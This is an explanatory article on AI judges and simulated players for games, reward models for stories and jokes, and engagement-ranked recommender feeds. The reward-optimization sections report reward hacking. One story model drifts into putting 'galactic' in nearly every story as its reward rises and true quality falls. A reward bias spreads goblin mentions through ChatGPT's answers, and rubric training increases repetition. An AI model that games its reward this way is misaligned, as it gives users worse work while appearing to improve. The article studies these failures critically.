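The groups' tastes differ sharply. Narrative Architects gave the adventure game Talisman 7.1 out of 10, while System Purists gave it 3.4. Social Lubricators and System Purists differed by four points in their ratings of the word game Unspeakable Words.

MeepleLM infers what playing a game would be like from the rules, without playing it. Li and colleagues trained it to do this in three steps, based on a game-design framework called Mechanics–Dynamics–Aesthetics. The model identifies a relevant rule, infers what the rule leads players to do, and then infers how a given persona would feel about it. In Talisman, for example, players roll dice to move, which makes it hard to plan a route. A System Purist may find this maddening, while a Narrative Architect may find it adventurous.

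Reviewers seldom write out this reasoning in full, so a large language model reconstructed it from each review and rulebook. GPT-5.1 rejected reconstructions that contradicted the rating or invented details. Three experienced players checked 200 of the remaining reconstructions and judged them all acceptable. This shows that the reconstructions were plausible, though a reviewer's actual reasons may have been different. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce the reasoning, review and rating from a rulebook and a persona description.

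### How well does MeepleLM predict players' opinions?

Li and colleagues tested MeepleLM on 207 games that were not in its training data. They generated 100 reviews of each, choosing personas in the same proportions as in the real reviews.

| Model | Average error in rating | Mismatch in spread of ratings | Rank correlation | Players' opinions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 70% |
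| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 11% |
| MeepleLM without the rulebook | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 10% |

Lower is better in the first two columns of numbers, and higher is better in the others. MeepleLM did best on all four measures. Its clearest advantage was in reproducing the spread of opinion. GPT-5.1's ratings clustered around the middle, while MeepleLM also predicted the low scores that real players gave.

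The average error is a poor guide to whether a model can recognise a good game. Without the rulebook, MeepleLM had a smaller error than GPT-5.1 but could not rank the games at all. Most games have similar average ratings, so a model can keep its error small by learning what ratings are typical.

A developer choosing between two designs needs the ranking. The researchers measured it with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of games and, ignoring ties, equals

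$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The share of pairs in the right order is therefore (1 + τ)/2. MeepleLM, which was trained on 150,000 reviews, would pick the more popular of two games about 64% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for a coin toss. Published games may be an unusually hard test, since most publishers drop bad designs before release, and a judge might find it easier to tell a decent draft from a broken one. But well-known published games may also be easier to judge than new designs, because a language model may have read about them during its original training.

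The last column shows the share of opinions in real reviews that also appeared in the simulated ones, as judged by another language model. At 70%, the simulated reviews could give a designer a useful list of likely complaints. But the measure does not penalise complaints that no real player made, so the designer would not know which ones to act on.

Ten people also compared MeepleLM's reviews with GPT-5.1's without knowing which was which. Each read reviews of three games they had played and three they had not. They preferred MeepleLM's reviews 78% of the time for familiar games and 74% for unfamiliar ones, and they described its reviews of unfamiliar games as less like marketing. This suggests the reviews sound authentic and seem useful, but nobody then played the unfamiliar games to check whether the reviews were accurate.

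### PREFER: letting simulated players change the rules

A developer can go further and let an AI playtester's results decide what to change. *Fly, Fail, Fix* (2025) uses records of a reinforcement-learning agent's play to guide changes to a game's settings. *PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar loop of play and revision for card games such as Crazy Eights, using MeepleLM's five personas as players.

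A language model plays a game while acting as one of the personas. A language model then uses the record of play to score 12 aspects of the experience from 1 to 5, including mastery, curiosity, immersion and whether the difficulty suits the player. The researchers adapted these aspects from two questionnaires designed for human players. A separate request produces a rating of how much the persona would like to play again, from 1 (would actively avoid it) to 10 (an exceptional fit).

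PREFER then estimates which aspects matter to each persona. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₂ are the scores, the predicted preference of persona *p* is

$$f_p(x) = b_p + w_{p,1}x_1 + w_{p,2}x_2 + \dots + w_{p,12}x_{12}$$

The program fits the constant *b* and the weights *w* to that persona's ratings of other games. In the Crazy Eights experiment, the Thrill Seeker had a weight of 0.64 for suitable difficulty, so a rise of one point predicted a gain of 0.64 in preference. Its weight for mental effort was −0.72, so PREFER would try to reduce mental effort. PREFER starts with the aspect with the largest weight, positive or negative, and skips any aspect whose score can't move any further.

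A language model proposes a rule change to move the chosen aspect, and another step turns the new rule into working code. The persona plays the revised game, and PREFER accepts the change if it passes two tests:

$$d\,(x'_j - x_j) \geq 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_p(x') > f_p(x)$$

Here *x′* is the new scores, *j* is the chosen aspect, and *d* is 1 if PREFER's change was meant to raise that aspect and −1 if it was meant to lower it. The first condition requires the change to have its intended effect. The second rejects changes that improve the chosen aspect but worsen enough of the others to lower the predicted preference.

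In one trial, PREFER proposed two changes to Crazy Eights to make its difficulty suit the Thrill Seeker persona better. The first revealed a player's hand after they had drawn many cards, and it had no effect on the difficulty score. The second let players choose after each unsuccessful draw whether to stop or risk another, up to three cards. The difficulty score rose from 2 to 3, and the persona's score for wanting to play again rose from 2 to 6. These increases are what one would expect from the description of a Thrill Seeker, since the new rule adds a gamble.

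### What the 9.2% gain measures

Chai and colleagues ran PREFER on 30 games for each of the five personas, giving 150 cases. The average preference was 3.33, up from 2.93 for the original games and 9.2% above the 3.05 achieved by the best competing method. On the rating scale, 3 means "unlikely to replay", so the average simulated player was still unlikely to want another game.

The persona's rating rose in 39 cases, stayed the same in 107 and fell in four. The Thrill Seeker's ratings rose by an average of 1.17 points, which accounted for more than half of the total gain, while the Narrative Architect's rose by 0.07. The researchers suggest that a small rule change can easily add risk but can do less to develop a story.

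They also checked afterwards how other acceptance rules would have performed on the same pool of changes:

| Accept a change if | Changes accepted | Average gain | Better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes both tests | 103 | 0.41 | 39 / 107 / 4 |
| Predicted preference rises | 121 | 0.48 | 48 / 97 / 5 |
| The revised game works | 143 | 0.42 | 56 / 82 / 12 |

Accepting every change that worked would have produced a slightly larger average gain than the two-part test did. The test reduced the number of cases that got worse from 12 to 4, but it also rejected many changes that the personas would have liked. This comparison does not show that measuring the chosen aspect helps PREFER find better games, although measuring it may be a reasonable precaution if a bad change would do serious harm.

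Language models in the role of the personas played all of these games, with no human players. Their ratings were used both to fit the predictor and to measure success. If the simulated Thrill Seeker misrepresents what real thrill seekers enjoy, the error affects every stage, and the final score cannot reveal it. The predictor's accuracy has the same limitation, because the 82% figure is the share of pairs of games that it put in the same order as the persona.

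The 9.2% is therefore evidence that PREFER can find rules that suit a written description of a player. A human study could give volunteers the original and revised versions in random order and ask which they preferred. It could start with the 39 cases that improved and include some that stayed the same, in case people notice improvements that the personas missed.

### A system that asks the player

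Developers can ask players about their enjoyment during play instead of predicting it in advance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for Street Fighter II, an early-1990s fighting game, in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*. They argue that an opponent trained only to win may be effective but dull to fight.

The researchers trained opponents with different rewards. All could earn points for doing damage, and extra terms encouraged particular styles, such as using special moves, throwing projectiles, keeping a distance or playing like a beginner. The training method also affected how interesting the opponents were. An opponent trained only against the game's built-in characters tended to memorise a series of button presses, because those characters always respond the same way. Opponents trained only against copies of themselves often ended up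 repeating one kick. The researchers combined both kinds of training to get more varied opponents.

After each match, the game prompts the player for feedback. The language model DeepSeek R1 then chooses the next opponent based on that feedback, the player's win rate and their previous opponents. Its instructions reflect the researchers' assumptions that people enjoy opponents who are close to their own skill level, use advanced techniques and vary in style.

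Wang and colleagues tested the system in a small user study and report that players' feedback on overall enjoyment supported it. The study is too small to show how well the system would work for most players, but it measures players' reported enjoyment, which PREFER's experiment does not. The design also depends less on the language model being right about people. If DeepSeek R1 wrongly predicts that a player wants a harder opponent, the player can say so after the match, whereas an AI judge that scores levels before release gets no such correction.

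Asking players after every match interrupts play, and their answers describe only how the last match felt. Someone who enjoyed each of 20 matches may still wish they had stopped after five.

### Boredom, fatigue and habit

Models have trouble following a person's experience even over a few minutes. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) tested whether models could identify changes in how engaging people had found 80 minutes of footage from 20 shooting games. Engagement here means a felt experience, not the amount of use. Across more than 4,800 experiments, the models generally did worse than human annotators. The study used models available by early 2025, and later ones may interpret video better.

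Boredom is harder to judge because the same events can be relaxing or tedious. Chai and colleagues gave several language models a record of the card game Authors in which the player made 26 successful requests in a row and won 13–0. One model scored the game 7 because progress was smooth, and another scored it 2 because there was little challenge or uncertainty. Both reactions are believable, and the record of moves does not show which one a particular person would have.

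Fatigue and habit develop over longer periods. A level that is fun at eight in the evening may be exhausting by midnight, and a daily reward that is a pleasant surprise in the first week may feel like an obligation by the tenth. MeepleLM can reflect some of this because reviewers mention games that became dull or began to feel like work. But it generates each review separately, with no record of earlier plays. PREFER's preference ratings come from one playthrough of each version. Neither system would detect that a player had grown tired of a game or was opening it out of habit.

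A developer could give a simulated player a memory and have it play every day for a month, but would need reports from people over the same month to know whether its reports of boredom came at the right time. Until someone makes that comparison, an AI judge's score is at best a prediction of how a game feels early on. This limitation matters most for games that aim to bring people back every day. In their ethics statement, Collins and colleagues warn that models which better predict what people find engaging could help designers make harmfully addictive games.

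### When the generator and the judge make the same mistakes

A studio may use one language model to design games and another to judge them. If both have learned similar ideas about games from similar text, the designer may produce the kind of flaw that the judge overlooks. Repeated revision then raises the score without removing the flaw. This can happen even if the models don't favour their own work. When Chai and colleagues had five language models rate one another's playthroughs without knowing which model had played, they found no clear sign that the models preferred their own.

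Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error of *n* judges is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the ratings of five AI judges cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to 60%, and no number of judges can bring it below half.

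There is some evidence that models share errors. In the study of 121 board games, the models without reasoning training agreed more with one another than with people about who was likely to win. Chai and colleagues' five judges, all released in 2026, also broadly agreed about which of 91 card games were best. Bingo and Klondike, which many people know as Solitaire, were near the bottom for all five, with average scores between 1.8 and 3.0. Millions of people play both games, but the low scores aren't necessarily wrong, because people may play Solitaire from habit or to pass the time, and the judges were rating particular playthroughs. Still, part of bingo's appeal is the company and the prizes, which a record of moves leaves out for every judge. The judges' priorities were also less like the Social Lubricator's than any other persona's.

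Personas can make judges differ more, but the differences may come from stereotypes. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 studies for companies that used simulated customers and professionals. In one, simulated medical specialists reviewed the same patient record. The association between their profession and what they considered most important was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to 0.06 without the descriptions of each specialist. Real specialists probably vary more within each profession than 0.93 implies. In another study, simulated clients with personas preferred one revision of a contract by 17 percentage points, and those without personas preferred the other by 16, although other differences in the instructions may have contributed. The paper presents its results as hypotheses to test on people.

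A game studio could use AI judges in the same way, to discard broken or lopsided levels and choose which of the rest to give to human playtesters. It should also give playtesters a random sample of the rejected levels, because otherwise it won't find out whether the judges are rejecting good ones.

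## How are rewards built for stories and jokes?

No program can check whether a story or joke works on its audience, so developers have tried three other ways to build a reward. They predict which of two pieces readers will choose, have an AI judge score each piece on a list of named qualities, or replace the creative task with a game that has a right answer.

### Learning from readers' votes

People post short stories in response to prompts on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used these votes to train reward models for fiction. They paired stories, treated the one with more upvotes as the one readers preferred, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores as with game levels.

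Raw vote counts would have been misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy. Another, trained on about a million pairs without the length rule, reached 70% but was strongly biased toward longer stories.

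The best reward model picked the voters' choice between two human-written stories 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best off-the-shelf AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 50% for random guessing. To test the reward model on AI writing, Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed 46 people the ones it ranked highest and lowest. The readers favored the top-ranked story by a small margin, choosing it 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time.

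In a newer test, a judge must pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would score 25%. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the best existing judge scored 66.3%, while their own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs, scored 75.0%. Existing reward models also tended to favour AI-written stories over human ones. But the paper's data rely heavily on AI judgments. Language models ranked most of the test stories before people checked the rankings, and a language model picked the winner in roughly half of the training pairs.

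Researchers disagree about whether a judge should reason before it chooses. In *LitBench*'s experiments, writing out reasons lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72%. But in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a judge that reasoned first matched expert labels 68.3% of the time, against 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model. The training may explain the difference. *LitBench*'s judge learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, whereas the judge in *Rewarding Creativity* also went through reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy by about five or six points.

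Once a reward model exists, a common way to train a writer is to generate several stories for one prompt and compare each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_G}{G}$$

Here *r* is a story's score and *G* is the number of stories. Training makes stories with a positive *A* more likely and stories with a negative *A* less likely. If four stories score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so only the story that scored 3 has a positive *A* and becomes more likely.

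### Scoring a joke with a rubric

A rubric is a list of qualities with instructions for scoring them. The Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics to train Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025 that became known for its writing. As *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* explains, Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers using existing preference data. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another copy of K2 compared the answers in pairs against the rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the judge during training, partly with tasks that have checkable answers, so that the judge would improve along with the model it was scoring.

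Moonshot's core rubric for K2 covered clarity and relevance, conversational fluency and engagement (showing interest in the topic, not amount of use), and objectivity. To block easy tricks, a second set of rules barred responses from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot also used unpublished rubrics for particular kinds of request. None of the published criteria mentions plot, surprise or humour, yet K2 led a creative writing leaderboard soon after its release. The ranking does not show how much the rubrics contributed, since K2 differed from its rivals in many other ways.

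A rubric for jokes might multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Take this joke: "Our village has put a defibrillator outside the bakery. The bakery has taken it personally." A longer version goes: "On Tuesday our village, Upper Wimbling, put a £1,249 red defibrillator outside Brenda's Bakery on Mill Lane. Brenda has taken it personally." With made-up weights and scores, the result could be:

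| Quality | Weight | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses specific details | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ends on the punchline | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sticks to one idea | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wastes no words | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **0.80** | **0.95** |

The long version scores higher because it is full of details, even though the price and the street name only delay the punchline. A developer who reads the table can see the cause and swap the weights for detail and brevity. The short version then scores 0.95 and the long one 0.80. This is the main argument for rubrics, because a reward model trained on votes might make the same mistake but has no line a developer could read and correct. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* adds that measuring with incomplete categories is better than not measuring, provided the categories are consistent and hard to game.

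The argument against rubrics is that a joke can have every listed quality and not be funny. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a model trained on people's choices can learn qualities that nobody has managed to describe. Adding more items does not necessarily help. In *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, the most common fault listed for losing jokes is a "weak punchline", at 69%. If a rubric includes that item, the judge still has to decide what is funny, which the rubric was supposed to specify.

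Rubrics can also have side effects. Moonshot acknowledges that its rules may make K2 sound confident even when a question is uncertain, because they favour clear, direct answers and discourage hedging. In fiction, the same preference could lower the scores of stories with a hesitant narrator or an ambiguous ending.

### Word games with a right answer

In the board game Codenames, one player gives a single-word clue that should lead teammates to several target words and away from the other words on the board. The clue "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". Finding a link takes some imagination, but anyone can check whether the teammates guessed correctly.

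Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used a simplified version of the game to train language models without any human ratings. The model being trained writes a clue and says how many words it refers to. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees the shuffled board and makes that many guesses. If *T* is the set of target words, *N* the set of other words and *G* the set of guesses, the reward is

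$$\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} - \frac{|N \cap G|}{|N|} - \frac{|G \setminus (T \cup N)|}{|G|}$$

The first term is the share of targets found, the second is the share of other words guessed by mistake, and the third is the share of guesses that are not on the board. Suppose the board also contains "train", "river", "lemon" and "ghost", and the guesser responds to the clue "platform" with "stage", "altar" and "train". The reward is 2/3 − 1/4, or about 0.42. A safe clue for "chair" alone would earn at most 1/3. The formula therefore encourages ambitious clues, even when they cause a mistake.

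The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on 3,680 examples, divided between writing clues and guessing. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity benchmarks and got slightly worse at reasoning. The two smaller models got better at reasoning but became less creative. The method may need a model above a certain size, but three models are too few to show where the threshold is.

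These benchmarks test creativity, and no one measured whether people enjoyed the results. The reward also depends on what Gemini associates with a word, so a model could learn clues that would baffle human players. It is hard even to design a suitable game for jokes. A good punchline should be surprising, so a program could check that a guesser fails to predict it, but a random sentence would also pass that test.

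### What optimization does to the writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model for a long time using the reward model from *LitBench*. The model wrote 16 stories for each prompt and learned from the differences in their scores. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps. The model's score on EQ-Bench, a separate creative writing benchmark that the researchers used to estimate true quality, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

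A small preference in the reward is enough to cause this. Suppose space adventures score 2.1 and all other stories score 2.0. If the writer produces space adventures with probability *p*, its average reward is

$$2.1p + 2.0(1 - p) = 2.0 + 0.1p$$

which is highest when *p* is 1. Readers may well like a space adventure slightly more than the alternatives, but not the hundredth in a row. The reward model scores each story separately, so the hundredth earns as much as the first. The formula for Mario levels has a similar loophole.

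OpenAI encountered the same problem with ChatGPT, which offered a "Nerdy" personality, after training its models with a reward for that playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins also became more common in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. OpenAI suggests that the habit can spread further when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. The company notes that a single goblin could be charming, and people complained only once goblins kept appearing.

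Rubrics do not prevent repetition either. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model's score for repeated phrases in its stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on ordinary rubric rewards. Some stories also contained stray non-English text mid-sentence, which the training had apparently rewarded. A version that used a staged curriculum and compared stories in pairs lowered the repetition score to 7.5, so the outcome depends on how the rubric is used.

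Baldo and colleagues tried to catch such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent stories and their scores, looks for patterns that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and can add a penalty to a list. Each penalty that applies to a story subtracts half a point, so a story that scores 12 but shows two of the listed habits ends up with 11. With this method, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The approach combines a learned reward with a rubric of things to avoid, which developers can read. It still works only for habits the language model detects, usually after they have begun to spread.

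### What AI models prefer and what people vote for

AI judges may also differ from people in what they value. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Because popular questions attract more votes, the study compared answers only with others to the same question and sorted them into four levels. For 900 questions, it took one real answer from each level and had models from four families write answers aimed at the same levels.

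The researchers scored every answer for logic, emotion and expression. The answers that models wrote for higher levels had more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, those with more explicit logic got slightly fewer votes, while those with more emotional appeal and memorable phrasing got more. A program trained to predict the levels of AI answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those levels, but only −0.07 with the levels of real answers. When AI judges ranked four real answers, they put the most-voted one first only 8% to 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

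In the study's human test, 100 people compared AI answers with matched real ones. They would rather like or endorse the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons, though they judged it more human-like in only 6.7%. A model may write something that people prefer to a typical real answer even if it misjudges what separates popular answers from unpopular ones. Zhang and colleagues also had a program rewrite passages that over-explained their reasoning. People preferred the revised answers 67.4% of the time, but the margins of error for the two preference rates overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance.

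The voters also judged answers differently from the 100 participants, who had to choose between two answers shown side by side. People vote by choice while using a site, so voting is a form of engagement, and votes don't count readers who enjoyed an answer but didn't react. Votes also depend on when an answer was posted, who wrote it and how prominently the site displayed it. Comparing answers to the same question reduces these effects but does not remove them, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model trained on upvotes therefore learns partly what people enjoy and partly what gets a reaction on a particular site.

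### Whose sense of humour?

The votes also come from Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and Fein and colleagues note that their reward model reflects the consensus of those groups. This matters especially for comedy. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a joke-writing competition, argues that humour works through different mechanisms, such as wordplay and broken expectations, and that no single definition of funniness is likely to be good enough for training.

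People agree little about which jokes are funnier. In *HumorGen*, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them. Random choices would have produced agreement on about 25%. An AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs.

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested five models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. For each sentence, a person had chosen one card from ten. The models chose the same card 13% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would match 10% of the time, and always picking whichever of the ten cards was most popular overall would match 19%. Only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Any two models agreed with each other more often, 21% to 45% of the time, partly because they shared habits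 unrelated to the joke, such as favouring certain topics. All five chose cards about bodily functions more often than people did. If a developer trains a comedy-writing model on one model's judgements and tests it with another, the results may look funnier than an audience would find them.

A single score fitted to combined votes also can't show whether people have different tastes or each enjoy a mix, and better judges would not fix this. Suppose 60% of people always prefer puns and 40% always prefer deadpan jokes. A Bradley–Terry model would score puns 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). It would give the same scores if every person liked both and chose puns 60% of the time. A writer that produces only puns would leave 40% of the audience without the kind of joke they prefer in the first case, but would do little harm in the second.

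The obvious remedy is a separate score for each person or type of audience, much as virtual playtesters use different personas. That takes a lot of data. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an experiment from 2019 and 2020, one person compiled about 7,400 ratings to train a model to write music they would like. In blind comparisons, that person preferred the trained model's pieces only 93 times out of 210. The author suspects there were too few ratings. Today's models may need fewer, but hardly anyone will rate thousands of jokes. Online services can record individual taste much more easily by logging what each person clicks, watches and skips.

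## What have recommender systems shown about engagement as a target?

Recommender systems have relied on logs of user behavior for well over a decade, and they are the best-documented case of engagement as a target. A typical system predicts how likely a person is to click on, share or linger over each post, combines the predictions into one score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. If the predictions are good, people use the service more, but it is harder to establish whether they also enjoy it more.

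### The case for ranking by engagement

Much of the evidence sits inside companies. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, pooled the knowledge of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute, and set it beside published studies and leaked documents. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a service. Several companies had tested this by giving some users a feed that mostly showed the newest posts first:

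| Experiment | Effect of the mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time spent after ten days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time spent over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time spent over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day |

A seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter) points to the same conclusion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement.

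These results count in favour of engagement as a target. Using Facebook is voluntary, so if people spend 20% less time there without the ranking, a natural explanation is that the ranking had been finding posts they cared about. A chronological feed can bury a friend's wedding photos under forty posts from a football club. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. That comparison makes engagement look somewhat better than it should, because the companies' usual ranking also penalised low-quality posts.

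The kind of engagement matters too. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to a mix of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had generally found that actions requiring time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were more valuable for retention than quick reactions.

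Retention can rise further if the ranking also scores the quality of each post, such as how informative or spammy it is. The gain can take months to appear. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing several quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and in both cases a test that short would probably have favoured the feed that did worse in the long run.

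Platforms also survey people about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train models to predict the answers. Several companies told the workshop that at least one of these predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

All of these experiments measure how much people use a service or whether they return to it. Drawing conclusions about enjoyment or benefit from these measures requires a theory of why people stay.

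### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without much worry.

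In Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model, a user views one item after another. Each item is worth *v* on average to the user's reflective self for as long as that self wants more. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*, called the content's span. Otherwise, further items in that session are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they would be doing instead. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just seen. With probability *p*, called the content's moreishness, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave.

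A session has two parts. During the first, the reflective self is still interested. It gets value from the first item, from a second with probability *q*, from a third with probability *q*², and so on, which gives an expected total of

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

During the second part, the reflective self would like to leave but the impulsive self may keep going. It takes one extra item with probability *p*, another with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected session length is therefore

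$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self gains *v* from each item in the first part but pays *W* for every item in both. Its expected utility is

$$U = \frac{v}{1-q} - W \cdot E[T]$$

This utility is a version of benefit, since it subtracts the value of what the user would otherwise have done during the session. If it would be negative, the reflective self foresees that and does not open the app.

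Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.2. The reflective self stays interested for 5 items on average, worth 10 in total. The impulsive self adds a quarter of an item. The session lasts 5.25 items and costs 5.25, leaving a utility of 4.75. The table shows what happens when the content changes:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
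| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (would be 14) | 0 (would be −4) |
| Interesting for longer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10.25 | 9.75 |

Making the content more moreish and making it interesting for longer both roughly double the session length, but the first cuts the user's utility by almost four-fifths while the second doubles it. A company that looks only at session length would count both changes as successes.

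If the company keeps raising *p* while *q* stays at 0.8, sessions get longer until *p* reaches 5/6, where the user views 10 items per session and gets zero utility. If *p* rises any further, the user quits. The company would see steady improvement and then a sudden departure, as happens with heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts. Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness would make this mistake if it took longer sessions to mean happier users.

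### When longer sessions are good

Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 towards 1 also raises the value of each item from 2 towards 3, with *q* still at 0.8. Utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* rises to 0.55, and then falls, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.9, where sessions are longest. A company that pursued longer sessions would help its users until *p* reached 0.55, but it could not tell from its logs when it had passed that point.

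Sessions can also become longer and worse for reasons other than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The user has no trouble stopping but needs longer to get what they came for. In the model, this means a longer span but less value per item. If *q* rises to 0.9 and *v* falls to 1.4, while *p* stays at 0.2, the session grows from 5.25 to 10.25 items and utility falls from 4.75 to 3.75.

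Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions differs from the content with the highest utility, the content with the longest sessions is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length gives users nearly the highest utility available.

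A company can find out which kind of content it has by asking people after a session whether the time was worthwhile and comparing their answers with session length. When *p* is smaller than *q*, very long sessions are mostly ones in which the person stayed interested. At the starting point in the table, a five-item session is worth about 4.3 on average and a ten-item session about 9.3. When *p* is 0.8, both are worth 1, so the extra items add nothing.

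The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. With *p* at 0.8, they want 5 items on average and view 9. The 4 unwanted items equal *p*/(1 − *p*), so the company can calculate that *p* is 0.8. It could also insert a break into the feed. People who still want more will carry on, while people kept there by the impulsive self get a chance to leave, so a rush of departures after breaks suggests moreish content. The company can also count visitors, because longer sessions are a warning sign when fewer people are opening the app.

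The model probably overstates how readily people quit. It assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the session will go. Someone who opens an app out of habit, or in response to a notification, skips that decision and could keep returning to sessions with negative utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their model never change, and that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. They don't estimate *p* or *q* for any real service, so the model only shows what could happen.

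### Losing the niche

Engagement can be a poor measure of what users value even if they don't act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose what they value most. The system repeatedly offers two items, and the user picks one or neither. Everyone moderately likes popular items. A few users love niche items, and the rest mildly dislike them.

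If users who would love a niche item are rare enough, a system gets the most picks by never showing one, so it never collects evidence of who those users are. Besbes and colleagues compared this approach with a mixed policy, which starts by offering one item of each kind and adapts to what the user chooses. For a company that gives substantial weight to the future, the mixed policy reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised utility by 53.4%. For a company that considers only the present, it reduced engagement by 10.6% and raised utility by 29.3%.

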